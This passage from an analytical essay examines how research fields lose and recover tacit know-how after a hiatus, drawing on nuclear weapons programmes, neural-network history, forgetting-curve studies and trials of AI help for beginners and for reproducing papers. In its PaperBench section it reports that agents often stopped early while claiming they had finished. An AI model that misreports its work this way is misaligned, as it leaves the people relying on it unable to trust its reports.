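Ritchie cites a 2021 report from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory which concluded that this had not worked. The test teams had dispersed long ago, first-hand knowledge had faded, and most of the equipment had fallen into disuse. John C. Hopkins, a retired associate director of Los Alamos, said that testing "would in essence have to be reinvented, not simply resumed". The analyst Geoffrey Steeves counted 15 specialties that staff would have to combine. Several of these specialists still practise their trades in other experiments,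 but nobody has combined the trades for an explosive test since 1992. This looks like a loss of transactional knowledge, although Sims did not describe it in these terms.

The Energy Department gave more optimistic figures in 2017. It planned on 6 to 10 months for a simple test with waivers from the normal rules, 24 to 36 months for a fully instrumented one, and 60 months for a test to develop a new capability. The range suggests that exploding a weapon is easier than learning something from the explosion, which takes instruments and people who know how to use them. Most of the skill that Hopkins described as lost was probably the skill needed to learn from a test.

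This question took on practical importance in autumn 2025, when President Trump announced plans for American nuclear tests to match those of other countries. Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor* reports that the announcement caused much confusion. It came during a 43-day government shutdown in which the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for the weapons, sent home 80% of its own staff. The contractors who run the laboratories and factories mostly had enough money in reserve to keep working.

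By 2026 nobody had tested an American weapon for 34 years, so few people with test experience can still be at work. Designers thought a newcomer needed five years' experience to be useful. Someone who finished a doctorate at 27 and had that much experience when testing stopped would be about 66 now, and someone with the full ten years of training would be about 71. Even a person who joined in the last year of testing would be around 60. A few veterans of testing may still advise younger colleagues, but almost all their successors will have learned from simulations and smaller experiments.

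The Stimson Center's *Securing the Future* (2026) reports that the government and the nuclear industry are both losing significant numbers of specialists to retirement. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has recommended that NNSA analyse what scientific and engineering staff it needs, so the agency apparently lacked an adequate analysis. GAO adds that NNSA has outlined plans to produce one. Scheber (2025) wants more experiments so that "inexperienced warhead designers" can develop their judgement. He also wants the country to produce weapon components faster, so he has reasons to stress the shortage, but the ages alone suggest he is right about the lack of experience.

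Smaller gaps have also taken years to close. In September 2025, Los Alamos recorded moving images of a plutonium sample at one of its accelerators for the first time since 2007. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The knowledge issue* (2026), one of the lead scientists had been working on the experiment since 2016. The magazine mentions complex equipment and extensive coordination among many groups, so lost skill may explain only a small part of those nine years.

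### Two factories that had to start again

Recovery is easier to judge in factories than in design offices, because inspectors can tell whether the product meets its specification. The standard example is Fogbank, the code name for a classified material used in American submarine missile warheads. Workers stopped making it around the end of the 1980s, and the government later dismantled the plant. NNSA needed more Fogbank when it decided to refurbish the warheads.

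According to the Government Accountability Office's *NNSA and DOD Need to More Effectively Manage the Stockpile Life Extension Program* (2009), the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) had kept few records of how workers made Fogbank, and almost everyone who knew how had retired or left. The trouble with Fogbank added $69 million to the programme's cost and delayed it by at least a year. The auditors also blamed the NNSA's management, because the agency had known that making Fogbank was one of the programme's greatest risks and had not handled that risk well.

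According to Los Alamos's *Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained* (2009), engineers rebuilt the process from historical records, but the product did not consistently meet the required quality. They eventually traced the problem to a modern cleaning step, which removed an impurity that the old process had left in the material. The original workers had not known that the impurity mattered, so their records did not mention it.

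Collins would call this unrecognised knowledge, like the baker's unscrubbed trough. The old staff could not have explained the impurity, because they did not know about it. This complicates the usual moral of the story, that managers should have kept them or interviewed them before they left. If they had stayed, they would presumably have made good material until the cleaning step changed, and then run into the same trouble. Continuous production would still have helped, because staff would have seen the quality fall just after a known change. The cause would have been much easier to find that way than by searching through hundreds of differences after a gap of more than ten years.

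Plutonium pits, the cores of nuclear weapons, have taken far longer. The Rocky Flats plant in Colorado made thousands of them before production stopped in 1989 amid an investigation of environmental crimes. The government gave the job to Los Alamos in 1996. According to Ritchie, an official estimated in 1998 that moving the work from Rocky Flats would take at least 12 years. Los Alamos produced its first pit for the arsenal in 2007 and made about thirty over the next few years, and then production stopped again. In October 2024 the laboratory completed the first pit for a new warhead. Hoagland, an NNSA official, told a Senate committee that this had re-established a "previously dormant" capability.

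One pit is far short of the 80 a year that Congress required NNSA to be able to make by 2030, a date officials have conceded they will miss. The Government Accountability Office found in 2023 that NNSA had neither a full schedule nor a full cost estimate, and identified at least $18 billion to $24 billion in likely costs. In October 2025, Scheber was still calling for an operational production line at Los Alamos and faster work on a second site in South Carolina.

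Records and skill alone do not explain the difference between the two cases. Fogbank had poor records and cost tens of millions of dollars to recover. Los Alamos National Laboratory says that Rocky Flats documented every process in detail and that its own staff now use those documents to make better decisions, yet restoring production has taken decades and will cost billions. Most of the money goes on buildings that can handle plutonium safely. The programme has also faced stricter rules and changing political support. Missing skill may well have added to the delay, but nobody has separated its effect from those of the other factors.

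The laboratory has also had trouble using its own records. It has accumulated millions of documents since the 1940s, and the manager of a project to make them searchable calculated that one person would need about 2,000 years to catalogue and index them. Older scanning software had misread many of the documents, so some knowledge was safely stored but practically impossible to find. The project's staff began by interviewing experts about how the main concepts fit together. They now use language models to summarise documents and pick out keywords, which experts can review, and the resulting tool searches more than two million documents.

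Search makes the archive much more useful, but that does not show whether a newcomer could do the work from the archive alone. The technical lead said that "most of the people who created that information are no longer here". Some experienced people remain who can tell her colleagues when a document is misleading. After a full hiatus, successors would have the same search tool but no experienced people to consult.

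### Neural networks after 1969

Neural-network research is a useful contrast because it had no treaty or secret factories, and its results were in university libraries. In the late 1950s, the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron, a machine that learned to classify patterns. In its simplest form, it multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs yes if the total is above a threshold. It learns by adjusting the weights after each mistake.

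In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that such machines have serious limits. In the best-known example, the machine should answer yes when exactly one of two inputs is on. Call the weights w₁ and w₂ and the threshold t. With both inputs off, the total is 0 and the answer must be no, so t cannot be negative. With one input on, the answer must be yes, so w₁ and w₂ must each be greater than t, and their sum must be greater than 2t. With both on, the answer must be no, so the same sum must be no greater than t. Because t is not negative, the sum cannot meet both conditions, so no weights will work.

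A network with an extra layer between input and output can solve the problem easily. But researchers had no good method for training the extra layer, and Minsky and Papert's intuition was that adding layers would be fruitless. In the usual version of the story, their book stopped research in the field until 1986.

The sociologist Mikel Olazaran (1996) disputed this in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, for which he interviewed many of the people involved. Neural-network researchers already knew that simple perceptrons were limited, and some leading groups had turned to other work before the book appeared because they could not train larger networks. The proofs did not settle what those larger networks could do. Olazaran argued that people came to read the proofs as ruling out neural networks in general because researchers with a rival approach,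 who programmed computers to manipulate symbols according to explicit rules, were gaining control of jobs and funding and stood to benefit from that reading. Researchers rewrote the history again after neural networks revived in the 1980s.

Research on neural networks also never quite stopped. Rosenblatt died in 1971, but James Anderson and Stephen Grossberg in the United States, Teuvo Kohonen in Finland, and Shun-ichi Amari and Kunihiko Fukushima in Japan continued to study networks through the 1970s, often in departments of psychology, engineering or biology. Bernard Widrow at Stanford, who had also failed to train networks with several layers, applied his learning rule to adaptive filters, which engineers use to cancel echoes on telephone lines. So the basic skill of adjusting weights to reduce an error survived in a neighbouring industry under another name, much as reactor engineers preserve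 some of the skills of weapons designers.

Researchers needed a way to train the middle layers for the revival, and they found it several times. Rosenblatt had described sending errors backwards through a network in 1962, but his units switched abruptly between on and off. A tiny change in a weight usually changed nothing in the output, so he could not calculate which way to adjust it. If the units respond smoothly, researchers can use calculus to find how each weight affects the final error, then adjust every weight slightly to reduce that error, a method called backpropagation. Arthur Bryson and Yu-Chi Ho published a closely related calculation in a control engineering textbook in 1969, the same year as *Perceptrons*. Paul Werbos proposed applying the idea to neural networks in his 1974 doctoral thesis, which attracted little attention. David Parker and Yann LeCun each arrived at versions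 of it by 1985, and David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it famous in 1986.

This was a different kind of loss from the one MacKenzie and Spinardi had in mind. Backpropagation was explicit, and anyone could have read Werbos's thesis, but few people were working on the problem it solved, so few could have seen its value. A thriving field would have had conferences and graduate students to spread the idea. Collins's physicists learned from conversation which papers were worth reading. There were few such conversations about networks in the 1970s, so a good paper was easy to miss.

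The 17 years between *Perceptrons* and the revival do not show how long it takes to recover a lost skill. Researchers in 1969 had never been able to train deep networks, so there was little to recover, and computers had become much faster in the meantime. Some craft probably disappeared. Rosenblatt's team had built a perceptron whose weights were electrical resistances adjusted by small motors, and keeping hundreds of them working must have taken practice. By 1986 researchers could simulate a network on an ordinary computer, so nobody had reason to relearn that craft.

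## How fast skill is lost: measurements and a model

Nobody measured how much know-how the interrupted fields lost each month. The closest figures come from factories, which record how many hours of work go into each ship or aircraft. If production slows for a year and the next ship takes more hours than the last one, the extra hours are a rough measure of the know-how the yard lost.

A shipyard can lose skill when workers leave, even if none of them forgets anything. A person can get rusty inside an organisation that is doing well. According to a model from anthropology, a whole population can slowly lose a craft that it never stops practising. These are different processes, so a shipyard's monthly rate of skill loss is a poor guide to how quickly a single researcher forgets.

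### Organisations

In 1936, the engineer T. P. Wright noticed that aircraft took less labour to build as a factory made more of them. His figures led engineers to adopt a rule of thumb, which the economist Benkard recounts in *Learning and Forgetting*, that labour and materials fall by 20% each time cumulative production doubles. The usual formula for this learning curve is

L = A × E^(−b)

where L is the labour needed for the next aircraft, E is experience, and A and b are constants. A b of 0.32 gives Wright's 20%, since 2^(−0.32) is about 0.80. In the traditional version, E is simply the number of aircraft built so far, so one from ten years ago counts as much as one from last month.

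Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990), in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, let old experience fade:

this month's experience = (1 − d) × last month's experience + last month's output

Here d is the rate of knowledge depreciation, the share of accumulated know-how that an organisation loses each month. If output is steady, experience levels off at monthly output divided by d, because the monthly loss then equals the monthly gain. A factory that loses 4% a month therefore never has more than 25 months' worth of experience, however long it has been open, and one that loses 25% a month never has more than four months' worth.

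If output stops completely, the share of skill left after m months is (1 − d)^m, where d is the share lost each month. Over a two-year stop, a 4% monthly loss leaves 0.96^24, or about 38%, and a 25% loss leaves 0.75^24, or about 0.1%. An organisation with the 4% loss would be slow and clumsy when it reopened, while one with the 25% loss would more or less be starting again.

Argote and colleagues studied the American yards that built Liberty ships, the standard cargo ships of the Second World War, and found that knowledge gained through production depreciated rapidly. *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, a blog post that quotes the complexity researcher César Hidalgo, gives their estimate as about 15% to 25% a month.

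*How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (Thompson, 2007) re-examined the same yards using National Archives data and found much less forgetting. Among other things, Thompson could control for changes in what the yards were building. A yard needs more hours when it switches to an unfamiliar design, and an analyst who does not know about the switch will mistake the extra hours for lost skill. Hidalgo gives Thompson's rate as 3% to 6% a month and says a yard would lose half its knowledge in about a year. That is right at 6%, but at 3% the yard would still have 69% of its knowledge after a year. Thompson wrote that the rate "may well be zero".

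It is also uncertain how much skill the shipyards had gained in the first place. In an earlier paper, *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, Thompson (2001) found that estimates of learning changed once he counted the yards' investment in equipment, and that some of the extra speed came from a drop in quality. In *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020) attribute about half of the fall in wartime production costs to experience and the other half to a general trend over time. Anyone who credits all of the improvement to practice will probably misjudge how much of it depends on continued practice.

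Benkard had better data, from the L-1011 TriStar, an airliner that Lockheed built between 1970 and 1984. He knew the labour hours for 238 of the 250 aircraft. Annual output varied between 4 and 42 aircraft, so there were slow periods in which forgetting could show. The first 112 aircraft followed an ordinary learning curve, and the 112th took about 226,000 hours, roughly a sixth as many as the first. Hours per aircraft then rose, even though Lockheed's cumulative experience was still growing, and peaked again in 1980 while output was recovering.

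A model in which experience depreciates fitted both halves of the record. A 1977 strike, economies of scale and the cost of changing output quickly did not explain the rise. Benkard's best estimate was that 4% of experience is lost each month, with a standard error of 0.3 percentage points, which leaves 61% after a year. At that rate, and with his estimate of 0.63 for b, a two-year stop in production would raise the labour needed for the next aircraft by about 85%.

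Lockheed's contract with its union probably made the loss of skill worse. When the company laid people off, senior workers could take the jobs of junior ones, who could then displace others. Filling one vacancy could move as many as ten people. A skilled worker might therefore stay at Lockheed but have to learn a new job.

Skill was also specific to the aircraft's design. In 1978, Lockheed introduced a version with a shorter fuselage, built in the same plants. Benkard estimated that only about 70% of experience carried over between the two, so the first of the new aircraft needed about 25% more labour than an old one would have. A field that restarts after a gap may face both forgetting and partial carry-over, because what it studies has changed. On Benkard's figures, someone returning after two years to a new version of the aircraft would have about 26% of the relevant experience (0.38 ×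 0.70). AI models probably change more in two years than the L-1011 did, but nobody has estimated the carry-over for alignment research.

None of this separates skill lost because people forget from skill lost because people leave. *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting* (David and Brachet, 2011) separates the two using records of which paramedic attended each of hundreds of thousands of ambulance calls in Mississippi. David and Brachet measured performance by the time from the alert to the patient's arrival at hospital, which averaged 36 minutes. Dispatchers sent whichever crew was near and free, so the best paramedics did not systematically get the easiest patients.

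David and Brachet found that ambulance companies kept about 70% of their experience from one quarter to the next, or about 25% over a year. Staff turnover contributed twice as much to the loss as the decay of individual skills did. In one of their fullest models, about 77% of the experience of those who stayed carried over each quarter, compared with 37% for those who had left. Those who left had therefore apparently passed on some of what they knew, perhaps through habits or advice that others still used.

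| Study | Organisation | Lost per month | Left after one year | Left after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argote and colleagues, as Hidalgo reports them | Wartime shipyards | 15–25% | 3–14% | 0.1–2% |
| Thompson, as Hidalgo reports him | Wartime shipyards | 3–6% | 48–69% | 23–48% |
| Benkard | Airliner factory | 4% | 61% | 38% |
| David and Brachet | Ambulance companies | About 11% | 24% | 6% |

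The estimates differ partly because the kinds of work differ. Benkard suggested that forgetting matters most where production takes a lot of labour, individual workers do most of the learning, and turnover is high. Fast-food restaurants fit that description, and Darr, Argote and Epple found rapid depreciation in 36 pizza stores, in *The Acquisition, Transfer, and Depreciation of Knowledge in Service Organizations* (1995). But Thompson disagreed with Argote's team about the same shipyards, so some of the variation must come from data and method. Forgetting is also almost impossible to detect when production is steady. Benkard pointed out that a factory with 25% learning and 5% forgetting can look just like one with 20% learning and no forgetting.

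For a research field, 4% a month is a more reasonable starting guess than 25%, since the highest estimate has held up worst. The two-year figures in the table are extrapolations, though, because these organisations mostly slowed down rather than closing for two years. The figures also measure efficiency at work that people could still do. A yard with 0.1% of its old experience could presumably still build a ship from the plans, very slowly. The formula also treats knowledge as draining away evenly, whereas a single impurity held up the makers of Fogbank for a long time.

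### Individuals

Turnover only matters to a closed field if its former members die or cannot be rehired. Those who can come back may still have forgotten a good deal. In *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (1998), Winfred Arthur and colleagues combined 189 results from 53 articles on people who had stopped using a skill. The loss of skill was close to zero within a day of training and reached 1.4 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's scores vary) after more than a year. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person after that gap would do about as well as someone who was at the 8th percentile when training ended.

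Arthur and colleagues found that people lost cognitive skills faster than physical ones, and accuracy faster than speed. David and Brachet cite older research that found speed more likely to fade than accuracy, so it is unsettled which of the two fades faster. They also cite evidence that people forget fixed sequences of steps, such as protocols, especially badly.

Skills that involve continuous adjustment last much better. In 1962, the psychologists Edwin Fleishman and James Parker trained people on a device that simulated steering an aircraft towards a target. After gaps of up to two years, people had lost very little skill and recovered it within the first few minutes of practice. Reading an ambiguous experimental result seems closer to the cognitive skills in Arthur's review than to steering, though none of these studies tested researchers.

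Most laboratory studies also train beginners for a short time. Charles Bailey's *Forgetting and the Learning Curve* (1989), which tested breaks of up to 114 days, found that forgetting depended on both how much people had learned and how long they had been away. A designer with ten years' practice might therefore keep far more than a student who took one course, and an average across mostly short courses could overstate how much an expert loses.

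Relearning is usually quicker than learning, but how much quicker depends on the task and the length of the gap. In the 1880s, the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus memorised lists of nonsense syllables and timed himself learning them again. He needed about a third less time after a day, and about a fifth less after a month. Nonsense syllables are among the hardest material to retain, whereas Fleishman and Parker's subjects needed almost no relearning. In both cases, people were returning to something they had already learned, an advantage that a successor who never met the old practitioners would not have.

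### Experts who hand the work to AI

People can also stop practising without leaving their jobs. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, looked for this at four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool in late 2021. The tool marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy. Doctors then used it for some examinations and not others, depending on the date.

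Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without the tool in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and 145 of 648 (22.4%) after. The 95% confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

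Other explanations are harder to rule out, because the study compared two periods and was not a randomised trial. Venet Osmani, a specialist in clinical AI, pointed out that the total number of examinations had also risen, from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been tired or in a hurry. With the tool switched on, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is still a lower rate than before they had it. Perhaps something else lowered both rates, or perhaps the tool only partly made up for lost skill. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and three months is a very short time to lose that much ability. They may instead have got out of the habit of searching as carefully, and that habit might come back within days.

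Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and switched off various kinds of automation. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand reasonably well, even though many said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with cognitive tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display. A study this small is weak evidence alone, but its results agree with the meta-analysis about cognitive skills.

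In programming, the best evidence is about people learning something for the first time. In an Anthropic study, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete tasks with a software library new to them, and gave a randomly chosen half an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, without AI, the assisted group averaged 50% and the other group 67%, a gap of about 0.74 standard deviations. The assisted group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner on average, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

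Not everyone with the assistant did badly. Programmers who asked it to explain ideas scored much higher than those who had it write the code. But they chose how to use it, so the keener ones may have asked more questions. The quiz also came straight after the task, so it doesn't show whether the gap would last. The largest gap was on questions about debugging, which people need to understand when they have to check the assistant's work. That knowledge therefore matters even if the assistant is always there, though programmers may not need the missing knowledge for routine code.

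These studies suggest how a field could lose a craft while people still work in it, though neither examined alignment researchers. An expert who delegates to AI for a few years gets rusty but can probably relearn fairly quickly, whereas a newcomer who has delegated from the start never learned the skill. The damage might therefore stay small until the people who trained before AI assistance leave, and a month of practice would not then repair it. The colonoscopy result, even if correct, is not evidence that this later, larger loss will happen.

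### Populations

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich modeled the slowest kind of loss in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004). He wanted to explain the loss of skills in Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia roughly 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the roughly 4,000 people there had one of the simplest toolkits anthropologists have recorded. They did not make bone tools or eat fish, although archaeologists have found bone tools and fish remains there from thousands of years earlier.

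Henrich assumed that everyone in a new generation tries to copy the most skilled person in the previous one. Most copies are worse than the original. The most common result falls short by an amount α, which is large for a craft that is hard to copy. Results vary between learners, and β measures the spread. Occasionally a learner gets lucky or has a good idea and surpasses the teacher.

Let z be the teacher's skill and N the number of learners. The formula follows from how skilled the best learner is likely to be.

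1. Henrich used a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the high side. The chance that one learner ends up below a level x is exp(−exp(−(x − z + α)/β)).
2. The chance that all N learners end up below x is that expression raised to the power N. This gives another Gumbel curve of the same width, with its peak β ln N higher.
3. The mean of a Gumbel curve lies 0.577β above its peak. The best new learner is therefore expected to differ from the old teacher by −α + β(0.577 + ln N).

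The average learner's expected distance from the teacher stays the same in every generation, so average skill changes at the same rate:

change in average skill per generation = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Setting the change to zero gives the smallest population that can keep a craft going:

N = exp(α/β − 0.577)

If α/β is 7, the minimum population is exp(6.423), or about 616 people. If α/β is 4, it is exp(3.423), or about 31. Below the minimum, skill declines each generation even though everyone tries to learn from the best. A population of 4,000 would lose only crafts with an α/β above about 8.9, which fits Henrich's view that Tasmanians lost difficult skills and kept easy ones. But nobody measured α or β for a Tasmanian craft, so the model shows only that the loss could have happened this way.

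Dwight Read (2006) disputed the Tasmanian case itself in *Tasmanian Knowledge and Skill*. He argued that the tools were adequate for the environment, and that hunter-gatherers elsewhere also use simple tools where conditions do not call for elaborate ones. On this view, people may have stopped making some things because they no longer needed them, which would leave the same gap in the archaeological record as losing the skill.

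Krist Vaesen and colleagues (2016), in *Population Size Does Not Explain Past Changes in Cultural Complexity*, also objected to the model's assumptions. Population has a strong effect in the model because everyone copies the best person available, but in many small societies children learn largely from their parents. If every child copied a parent, and skilled parents had no more children than others, the average change would be −α + 0.577β, which does not depend on N. Vaesen and colleagues also argued that the archaeological evidence conflicts with the model's predictions.

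Evidence from living memory is mixed too. Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd (2010) compared ten societies in Oceania and found that larger populations had more varied and more complicated fishing tools. But studies of hunter-gatherers have often found that the environment predicts their tools better than population size does. Island fishing may suit Henrich's model better because people on different islands need similar equipment, though ten societies is a small sample.

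Henrich did not write about research fields. His assumption that learners copy the most skilled person is more plausible there in one respect, because students seek out the best researchers they can find instead of learning only from their parents. It is less plausible in another, because students may not be able to tell who is best. Learners can easily judge a fishing net, but it is hard to judge a test for whether a model is hiding its intentions. If students copy the most confident or most famous researcher, a larger field gives them more people to copy without making them better at choosing.

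Researchers also have papers, code and recordings, which should make α smaller than it would be for a craft that people pass on only by demonstration. And a skill that falls out of use can survive in an archive, which the model doesn't include. So the thresholds of 31 and 616 should not be used as staffing targets. No one has estimated α/β for interpretability or any other research craft, and adding 1 to α/β multiplies the threshold by about 2.7.

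The model's logarithmic dependence on N probably does transfer. In the model, the reported fall from eighty good American weapons designers to about fifty lowers the change in skill by only 0.47β per generation, which would hardly matter unless the craft was already close to its threshold. N is the number of people who can learn from the best practitioner, which may be far smaller than the number who attend the field's conferences. A field of thousands could have only a dozen people learning a particular skill, all from one person.

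Academic generations are short, so a decline that took Tasmanians thousands of years might take a research field a few decades. If everybody stops at once, however, N is zero and the logarithm is undefined. Henrich's model therefore applies to a field that has become too small, but cannot be used to predict how much would survive a complete hiatus.

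## Experiments on whether instructions and AI help can replace a teacher

People who took up a field after a complete hiatus would have its documents but nobody to ask. Researchers can recreate this situation on a small scale by giving people or AI systems a task and the written record, but no access to experts. If the uninvention thesis is right, even capable newcomers should struggle. The best tests so far come from laboratory biology and machine learning, and most were meant to measure what AI systems can do.

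### Beginners in a biology laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment run in the summer of 2025. Over eight weeks, 153 people had 39 four-hour sessions in a well-equipped laboratory to complete five tasks, none of which involved a dangerous organism. Most of the participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' experience of the main techniques. The organisers told them what to achieve but not how, and taught them only safety and how to use a chatbot.

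The study randomly assigned 76 people to a group that could use the internet, including YouTube and old forum posts, but could not message anyone. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block risky biology questions. The staff who judged the results did not know which group had produced them.

Hong and colleagues had decided in advance that the main outcome would be completing the three central tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Five people completed all three without AI, and four did with it.

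| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio of success rates (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three central tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 77.6% | 81.8% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Growing human cells | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | 18.4% | 15.6% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Producing a harmless virus | 11.8% | 18.2% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
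| Measuring RNA | 6.6% | 10.4% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |

Every interval includes 1, so chance could explain each difference. But the trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit. Its planners had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish the central tasks. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The AI group was ahead on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps staff tracked, and it succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. After seeing the data, Hong and colleagues chose to pool all the tasks, and estimated that the success rate on a typical task was 1.4 times as high with AI, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

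So AI models from mid-2025 probably did not greatly improve what beginners could do, though they may have helped somewhat. Because those models are now more than a year old, the trial is a poor guide to what a beginner could do with a current one.

The results of the internet group, which had no AI, also bear on the uninvention thesis. The trial's planners had expected growing cells to be difficult, because mentors traditionally teach sterile technique and how to tell by eye whether cells are healthy. More than half of the internet group grew the cells without a mentor. Video may have helped. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, and video can show some of what Collins called ostensive knowledge, which words fail to convey. People who searched YouTube more were also somewhat more likely to succeed with the cells, although that could be due to chance.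 A field that wants to leave a useful archive should probably film its people at work.

The low success rates on the other tasks are harder to interpret because the trial had no third group with a teacher, so we don't know how many of these beginners would have finished in eight weeks with an experienced technician beside them. Some of the failures also had little to do with tacit knowledge. On the DNA task, the models often gave participants the wrong sequences and materials, which are facts that can be written down and checked. And the people who revive a closed field would probably be trained scientists from neighbouring fields, who would start with much more knowledge than an undergraduate.

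### Models that do well on practical tests

According to Hong and colleagues, earlier research had found that leading models outperformed experts on written tests about planning and troubleshooting laboratory experiments. They chose the models for their trial partly because of such scores.

One of these tests is the Virology Capabilities Test, in which specialists ask about laboratory methods and troubleshooting but leave out explicitly hazardous material. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) places a recent model, Beam, among the highest scorers, but cautions that the test measures practical knowledge rather than the ability to carry out a whole piece of work. Beam also answered only the text-only questions. The other 172 of the 279 questions need an image, and these probably come closest to testing the ability to judge something by sight.

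A model can beat specialists on a test yet make little difference to a beginner, partly because someone who understands the experiment wrote the test. That expert has already noticed that something is wrong and picked out the details that matter. A beginner has to do both before asking anything. Someone whose bread fails because his flat is cold may ask about the flour, and he will get a good answer about flour. The model could also explain the effect of temperature, but that won't help him unless temperature comes up.

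Beginners also have trouble recognising bad answers. Hong and colleagues suggest that this and a lack of skill in getting good answers from the models partly explain the gap. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI came to think it was helping them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. People who used the models more were not detectably more likely to succeed with the cells.

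Errors also accumulate over a long procedure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives good advice 90% of the time and a beginner needs good advice at each of ten steps. A beginner who caught none of the mistakes would succeed about 35% of the time (0.9^10), even though the model would score 90% on a test of the separate steps. An expert who caught half of the mistakes would succeed about 60% of the time.

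The two results are therefore compatible. Models can provide a great deal of knowledge about laboratory practice that people used to pick up mainly from colleagues, whether or not that knowledge counts as tacit. A trained scientist reviving a neighbouring field could probably use much more of it than the beginners in the trial could. But a written test can cover only the problems that someone has been able to write as questions.

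### Rebuilding methods from machine-learning papers

In machine learning, nearly all the work happens on a computer, so poor manual skill cannot explain a failure to reproduce a result. For *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, Raff (2019) tried to program the methods of 255 papers without looking at the original code. He counted a paper as reproduced if his version confirmed at least three-quarters of its claims, with some allowance for small differences. He reproduced 162 of the papers, or 64%.

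He also wrote to authors with questions about 50 of the papers. He reproduced 22 of the 26 papers whose authors replied, but only one of the 24 whose authors did not. He reproduced 68% of the other 205 papers, which were presumably easier on average.

This looks like the TEA laser case, in which nobody succeeded without talking to someone who had a working laser. The comparison is not a controlled experiment, because authors who answer email may also write clearer papers, and Raff thought that a reply might have made him try harder. More importantly, the help came by email. People put the missing knowledge into words within days or weeks of being asked, so it was closer to an unwritten recipe than to a cyclist's balance. Raff recalled that the papers had unclear notation, left out a step, or omitted a setting that looked minor but made a big difference to the result.

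Raff found no relation between a paper's age and his chance of reproducing it, even though the oldest dated from 1984, which is encouraging for anyone relying on an archive. However, most of the papers were from after 2000, and he was working in a thriving field, where he could use standard software and, for well-known methods, other people's lecture notes. He never reproduced a paper that needed a cluster of computers, which is a bad sign for research on large models. One paper took him four and a half years of intermittent effort. He also did all the work himself, so another programmer might have had trouble with different papers.

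OpenAI later built a test of the same kind of job for AI agents, which are models that can run programs and work through a task by themselves. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) uses 20 papers from a leading 2024 conference. Agents have to write all the code from scratch and run the experiments, without looking at the original code. The best agent in the main experiment scored 21.0%.

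For comparison, Starace and colleagues recruited eight people who had or were studying for a doctorate in machine learning, the competent newcomers the thesis is about. Three people attempted each paper, and the one who had done best after a week continued. On three papers, the best attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours of work, against 26.6% for OpenAI's model o1. The model's score mostly stopped rising after the first hour, but the people needed about 24 hours of work to overtake it.

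So capable people with a full paper earned fewer than half of the marks in 48 hours of work, or about six working days, although they could use AI assistants and each paper came with a list of clarifications from its authors. 48 hours is not long, so the result shows that rebuilding a method from a paper is slow, but it does not show that these people would have failed with another month.

### What a rubric score measures

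PaperBench scores each submission against a rubric, a list of requirements that OpenAI's staff wrote with one of the paper's authors. The 20 rubrics contain 8,316 requirements in total, each of which a submission passes or fails. They cover whether the code looks correct, whether it ran, and whether the results match the paper. The score is a weighted average, so a submission can score well without reproducing any of the paper's results. For example, correct code might carry 40% of the weight, running it 30%, and matching results 30%. An agent that wrote all the code correctly, ran half of it and matched no results would then score 0.40 + 0.15 + 0, or 55%.

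The marks an agent loses do not measure tacit knowledge either, because an agent can lose marks by giving up even when the paper leaves nothing out. Most of the agents in 2025 often stopped early, claiming that they had finished or had met a problem they could not solve.

A rubric also cannot list a requirement that nobody has recognised. The people who originally made Fogbank would have left the impurity out of a rubric because they didn't know it mattered. A rubric could still reveal such a gap indirectly. If an agent passes every requirement about the code, runs all of it, and gets a different result from the paper's, the paper and the rubric may both be missing something.

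### Scores in 2026

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research*, ran newer systems on all 20 PaperBench papers. Their own team of agents scored 33.7%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 29.5%. These scores are not comparable to the 41.4% that people achieved, because that figure covers only three papers and came from a different grader.

The agents in the team leave notes for one another in shared files, including records of what they tried and why it failed. When Chen and colleagues removed these files, the PaperBench score fell by 6.4 points. Human researchers usually leave records of failed attempts out of their papers.

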